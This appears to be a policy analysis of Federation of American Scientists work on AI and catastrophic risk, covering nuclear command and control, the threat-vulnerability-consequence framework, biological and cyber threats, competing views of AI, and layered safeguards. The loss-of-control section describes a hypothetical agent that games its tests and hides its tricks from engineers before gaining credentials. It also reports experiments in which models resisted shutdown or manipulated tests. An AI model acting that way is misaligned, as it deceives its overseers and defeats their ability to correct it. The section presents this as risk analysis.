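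To launch a safe first strike, a country would have to locate nearly all of its enemy's hidden weapons at the same moment and destroy them before they moved. Tracking some of the enemy's submarines would not be enough, and the defender could respond with decoys, better concealment or more missiles. Countries with small arsenals have the most to fear, because an attacker would have fewer weapons to find and destroy.

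Fear of being tracked could be dangerous even if the tracking does not work. A defender cannot inspect its rival's software, so it has to guess how much the rival can see. If it overestimates, it might build more warheads or keep its missiles ready to launch at short notice, and either would make the rival less safe.

The 2025 workshop's participants expected the same problem with automated launch. A country might assume that its rival had connected early-warning sensors directly to missiles, even if the rival had automated nothing. It would then worry that any false alarm on the other side could start a war, and in a crisis it might see attacking the rival's command system as the only way to prevent one.

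Denials that nuclear launch has been automated are difficult to verify, and some governments may not want to issue them. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, discuss how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A leader who agreed with them might prefer to leave an enemy guessing about how much of the launch process was automatic. The uncertainty that strengthens the threat would also encourage the enemy to plan for the worst case.

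The workshop's fourth panel covered China and drew on two academic specialists in the country's nuclear and AI policy. The main question was whether anything China was doing, or might do, with AI in its nuclear forces should change American decisions about AI in U.S. nuclear forces. The workshop's list of findings includes this question but no answer to it.

A Chinese decision to automate would be a poor reason for the United States to install a similar system, because it would not make an American model more accurate or its advice easier to check. The United States would still have reason to study the Chinese system, since Chinese choices clearly matter to American planners in some ways. If China could launch faster, for example, the United States might want better sensors or more secure communications.

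China might gain more from AI in weapons design. Long expects the United States to benefit a great deal because it has the largest record of past nuclear tests to train on. China has the money and computing power but much less test data. He thinks its designs could advance very quickly if it obtained such data or resumed full-scale testing. That possibility would give a country worried about falling behind a new reason to break the informal halt in nuclear testing.

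### Uses that could lower the risk

FAS does not consider every use of AI bad for stability. The uses it would prioritize include sorting satellite images, spotting anomalies, finding software weaknesses and helping to verify agreements. Participants in the 2026 roundtable rejected the division into "pro-AI" and "anti-AI" camps. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, similarly revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks.

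In arms control, inspectors or outside analysts could use AI to compare thousands of images of missile bases and pick out the few that show unexpected construction. A government has less need to assume that a rival has moved its missiles if it has good evidence that they are still in place. A person can check each image the AI picks out, and there is usually time to do so.

Software that counts mobile missiles to verify a treaty is very similar to software that finds them for an attack. The difference lies mostly in how fast and how often it receives new images. A monthly count would reassure both sides, but a live feed could threaten the missiles it tracks. Negotiators could try to write an agreement that limits how often each side receives images and shares the results with both governments.

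Better information does not always settle an argument. Ankit Panda's background paper for the 2026 roundtable gives the example of the first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949. American aircraft detected radioactive traces, but analysts disagreed about whether a weapon had produced them, and President Truman seems to have remained doubtful for years. Leaders may also doubt an AI model's findings, especially if nobody can explain them.

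### Steps between rivals

FAS recommends starting with small agreements. Participants in the 2026 roundtable doubted that anyone could create an AI equivalent of the nuclear nonproliferation system. That system works partly because inspectors can account for uranium and plutonium, and they have no comparable way to account for software. New START's expiry also left Washington and Moscow without a treaty to which they could add rules on AI.

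FAS instead proposes confidence-building measures, limited steps that lower the chance of misreading a rival. It would start with shared terms, and in the capstone it wants the United States, Russia and China to agree on what "strategic stability" means. An agreement to keep "AI" out of "nuclear decisions" would mean little if one government thought it covered only launch orders and another thought it also covered early warning. Long regards promises to keep a human central to the decision as the easiest part, and expects verification and transparency to be much harder because governments are so secretive about nuclear command.

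Crisis channels would help most in a case like the destroyed radar, since A could tell B within minutes that it had not meant to attack a warning system. The 2026 report mentions CATALINK, a concept for crisis communications between leaders that would keep working when ordinary networks failed. B would still have to decide whether to believe the message. Countries could make such messages easier to believe by agreeing in peacetime not to attack each other's nuclear warning systems, but they would have to reveal which radars those were, and an enemy could use the list to choose targets.

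The third proposal is regular dialogue between experts, either without officials or with officials attending unofficially. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes one such dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which two outside organizations ran from January 2022 to December 2024. It included experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and continued through nearly three years of full-scale war in Ukraine. Such talks cannot bind a government, but they can produce definitions and draft rules for officials to use later.

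Official interest is weak at the moment. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz writes that militaries are adopting AI quickly while international cooperation struggles. The United States and China were less engaged at a recent summit on military AI, so middle powers will have to lead if they want rules soon, although most of them have no nuclear weapons to put under those rules.

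Governments can do some of this work without waiting for their rivals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every nuclear-armed country to review, with AI in mind, its safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A country could search its systems for entangled radars and untested software, fix any problems it found and, without publishing the details, tell its rivals it had done so.

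## Where AI stands among catastrophic risks

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) does not mention AI in its Global Risk program's mission statement, but the program's largest recent project was about AI. The two are consistent if AI matters mainly for its effect on other risks, which is mostly what FAS concluded. A staff member who worked on the project wrote for FAS that AI changes the "speed, scale, complexity, and interaction" of existing risks. In its capstone report, FAS likewise finds that AI is not currently creating entirely new kinds of harm. But it also considers the possibility that AI systems could escape human control and become a threat themselves.

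### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

The capstone organizes its analysis around a rule of thumb that American security agencies often use: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence (TVC). Threat covers who might cause harm, what they want and what they can do. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that would let them succeed, and consequence is the resulting harm.

FAS puts no numbers into the formula, but an invented example shows how it works. Suppose a country expects one terrorist attack on its water plants every ten years, or 0.1 a year. Each attack has a 0.2 chance of success, and a successful one kills 1,000 people:

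0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20 expected deaths a year

Now suppose AI helps more groups plan attacks, which doubles their number. The plants install AI software with flaws that double the chance of success, and failures spread so quickly that twice as many people die:

0.2 × 0.4 × 2,000 = 160 expected deaths a year

Doubling all three factors makes the risk eight times as high. Halving the original factors instead would cut expected deaths from 20 to 2.5. FAS gives the example of polio, where vaccination greatly reduced the risk without eliminating the virus.

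The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticized the formula in a 2008 article about terrorism. One problem is that the factors are not independent, because attackers choose their targets. In the invented example, the 0.2 chance of success might be an average over ten plants, with 0.8 at the weakest. Attackers who know which plant is weakest will go there, raising expected deaths from 20 to 80 a year. If the government then strengthens that plant, they may move to the next weakest.

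The Federation of American Scientists cites Cox's article and concedes that TVC is a heuristic, not a literal equation. This is a more accurate description of the framework, but it means TVC cannot show whether AI is a bigger danger than a pandemic or how much a government should spend on each. It works better as a checklist for asking which of the three factors a policy would change.

The formula also handles accidents poorly, because taken literally it puts the risk at zero when nobody means any harm. To cover them, FAS turns to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and whose failures spread faster than operators can diagnose them. But researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control found that disciplined organizations can run dangerous systems safely. Their findings may be hard to apply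 to AI, because one AI system can depend on several companies in different countries, and even its developers may not understand why it failed.

### Biology and cyberattacks

FAS held a roundtable on biology in June 2025 and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). According to the paper, AI could supply some of the knowledge that would-be attackers lack, but they would still need materials and laboratory skill. FAS wants governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect outbreaks earlier and prepare medical countermeasures. Most of these measures would also help in a natural pandemic, so the money would not be wasted even if AI never helped a bioterrorist.

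FAS considers cyberattacks, which require no laboratory, perhaps the most immediate route to a worst-case outcome. An attack on a power grid could spread to communications and military systems before anyone knew who was responsible. The capstone's main proposal for countering this threat is to give trusted defenders early access to AI that finds software flaws.

How urgent the risk from AI seems depends on what a person expects of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, the Federation of American Scientists' short guide for officials, describes three reactions to AI-assisted cyberattacks. People who think AI is mostly hype would call the danger overrated. Others would expect defenses to spread over the next couple of decades and keep the attacks manageable. Those who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at intellectual work, would want drastic new regulation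 soon.

### Three views of AI

The capstone calls these views "mirage", "normal technology" and "autonomous power".

| View | Who acts | Historical comparison | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage | People who promote, buy and misuse AI | Cryptocurrency and earlier AI booms | Fraud, wasted investment and systems that don't work |
| Normal technology | People and institutions that use AI | Steam and electricity | Unreliable systems in critical services, and dangerous tools in more hands |
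| Autonomous power | Increasingly, AI systems themselves | Biological evolution and pandemics | Loss of control and concentration of power |

People who hold the mirage view point to selective demonstrations and to how developers can game benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. They also doubt that AI companies will become profitable.

People who see AI as a normal technology point to economic history. Electricity raised productivity only after factories reorganized around it, and AI may also take decades to have its full effect. Supporters of this view add that AI models can solve a hard problem and then fail at a similar one, so the models work better alongside people than in place of them.

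The autonomous power view has two kinds of support. One is how fast AI is improving, especially at software engineering. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, each generation of models could help build the next, and progress would accelerate. The other is a theoretical argument that a capable system pursuing almost any ambitious goal would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, because both would help it succeed.

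Much of the disagreement comes from people looking at different evidence. One person may be studying benchmark scores and another a failed government purchase, and both can be right about what they see.

FAS works mainly with the normal technology and autonomous power views because it thinks they make the questions about global risk most visible. That choice is reasonable for a program on catastrophes, but a report that mostly sets aside the mirage view, in which AI disappoints, is bound to find more routes to disaster. The mirage view also matters more to catastrophic risk than FAS's choice suggests, since hype could lead an army to trust a bad model and misread an attack just as badly as an army with a good one.

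### When a vulnerability creates the threat

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. A threat is usually easy to tell apart from a vulnerability, as a burglar is from an unlocked door, but in a loss of control the vulnerabilities can create the threat.

Suppose a company trains an AI agent to repair software and rewards it whenever the repaired program passes a set of tests. The agent learns to pass some tests without fixing the program. Engineers penalize the tricks they notice, which teaches the agent to hide them. It then does well in its final evaluation, so the company gives it passwords and access to cloud computers. The Federation of American Scientists compares a system in this position to an insider threat, such as a disloyal employee with valid credentials. Better oversight would have reduced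 both the vulnerability and the threat, so Cox's objection applies especially strongly here.

The capstone describes two routes to a loss of control. In a "fast takeoff", AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates until people can no longer control the results. In "gradual disempowerment", people hand over decisions bit by bit to systems they understand less and less. FAS illustrates the possible scale of a rapid loss of control with the NotPetya malware of 2017, which caused over $10 billion in damage, and COVID-19, which cost more than $10 trillion. Both show that something that copies itself can do great harm without any intelligence, but they don't show how likely an AI system is to do the same.

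More direct evidence comes from experiments in which models resisted shutdown or manipulated the conditions of a test. Critics reply that researchers often set up artificial situations that encourage such behavior, and that showing a model can do something does not show that it is likely to. In May 2026, FAS judged that current systems did not yet appear to have all the abilities needed for a loss of control.

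The program's paper on the subject is *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). Its introduction describes the paper as a summary of a roundtable on AI and biology, apparently because someone copied the text from the biology paper. The capstone lists a separate roundtable on AGI, frontier systems and autonomous power.

By the time of the capstone, FAS was wary of the term "AGI", partly because some definitions depend on business outcomes. It wanted the government to set narrower thresholds, such as the ability to work alone for long periods or to operate without human support. These would be more useful to officials than a disputed definition of general intelligence because testers can check, for example, whether an agent completes a week's work unaided.

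Expectations about AGI could be dangerous before anyone builds it. A government that expects slow progress might rely on export controls and industrial policy. A government that thinks a rival is about to gain a permanent lead might weaken its own safety rules or sabotage the rival's data centers. An AI system that had escaped control would raise a different problem, because deterrence and crisis hotlines depend on an opponent that governments can identify, reassure and bargain with.

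### The Future of Life Institute and its critics

The project's funder, the Future of Life Institute, is firmly among those who worry about AI gaining autonomous power. In its 2023 open letter, quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, the institute asked whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The institute's Anthony Aguirre compares full AGI to a new and more capable species in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

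Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They object to treating AI as "a separate species" and expect people and institutions to stay in charge as they adapt to it. They would rather make society resilient than restrict who can have powerful AI, because they think restrictions would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) treats loss of control over AI as a serious policy concern and wants limits on the most dangerous capabilities, but it does not call for a ban and says that reducing the risks does not require halting innovation. FAS therefore gave its funder's main worry a prominent place without adopting the funder's most important demand.

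FAS defends this position by looking for policies that would be useful whichever view is right. Better testing and stronger hospitals would help in almost any future, but they may be far too weak a response if the institute is right. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, restricting access to powerful models could delay useful work for little gain in safety.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

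Participants in the February 2026 roundtable found the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons informative but incomplete, according to a Federation of American Scientists report. If AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, governments might hope to control it in a similar way. Both technologies have civilian and military uses and have attracted enormous investment. The report puts the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and spending on AI data centers at over $400 billion.

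Private companies account for most of that AI spending, whereas governments paid for the atomic bomb and controlled it from the start. Several participants thought calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AI obscured this difference. The US Army never had to negotiate with a supplier over how it could use the bomb, but in February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a dispute over the company's rules for how customers may use them.

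Some people propose controlling computing power, or "compute", the way inspectors control uranium and plutonium. In his background paper for the roundtable, Ankit Panda explains why this would be harder. The International Atomic Energy Agency can say in advance how much nuclear material matters, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. But there is no obvious amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous, because a developer with better data or training methods could get a more dangerous model from the same chips.

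The nonproliferation treaty also rests on a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work toward disarmament. Panda thinks a similar bargain for AI would be hard to find. One reason may be that the same model can serve peaceful and dangerous purposes, so a country that shared a model for peaceful use could also be giving others a dangerous capability.

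AI may not have a "Hiroshima moment". The world learned of the atomic bomb when the United States destroyed Hiroshima, but AI could spread gradually through armies and economies, as electricity did.

Panda finds more practical lessons in how people handle nuclear weapons. The United States vets everyone who works with them, and he suggests similar checks for people who run AI in sensitive military jobs, partly because some users have behaved differently after interacting with AI systems. He also points out that misperception and poor communication drove the Cuban Missile Crisis, so a safe model will not be enough if the organization using it is careless.

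### A foundation and five pillars

FAS borrows the "Swiss cheese" model from safety engineering, in which every layer of defense has holes and disasters happen when the holes line up. The Federation of American Scientists therefore recommends several layers, which it calls a foundation and five pillars:

- **Foundation: government capacity.** The government should hire more technical staff, expand the Commerce Department's AI testing center and create a reserve of outside experts for emergencies.
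- **Pillar 1: testing and early warning.** Evaluators should measure how reliably people and AI work together in realistic conditions. The government should also track how much AI research AI itself is doing.
- **Pillar 2: technical controls.** These include limits on advanced chips, written safety plans from developers and protection against the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that contain a model's abilities.
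- **Pillar 3: rules for deployment.** High-risk uses would need independent review, audit logs and operators with enough time and authority to overrule the system.
- **Pillar 4: an advantage for defenders.** Trusted defenders would get powerful tools first, and developers would delay or restrict wider release of the most dangerous ones.
- **Pillar 5: resilience.** Governments should strengthen cyber defenses and public health, rehearse for disasters and plan how to shut down an AI system that has escaped control.

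The list is sensible but leaves the hardest choices open. FAS gives no budget and does not rank the measures. It warns that measurement could become "dashboard theater" if nobody acts on the results, but its summary does not settle which indicators should trigger action. The guide for officials says that indicators should be tied to decisions but names no thresholds. Without an agreed response, officials could easily end up arguing about what a result means while the technology advances.

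FAS also asks whether evidence about a risk will arrive in time for governments to act on it. Developers hold much of that evidence, so officials who rely on what companies choose to share may see it late. A government office that can test models itself would probably see it sooner, which is a strong argument for setting up such an office first.
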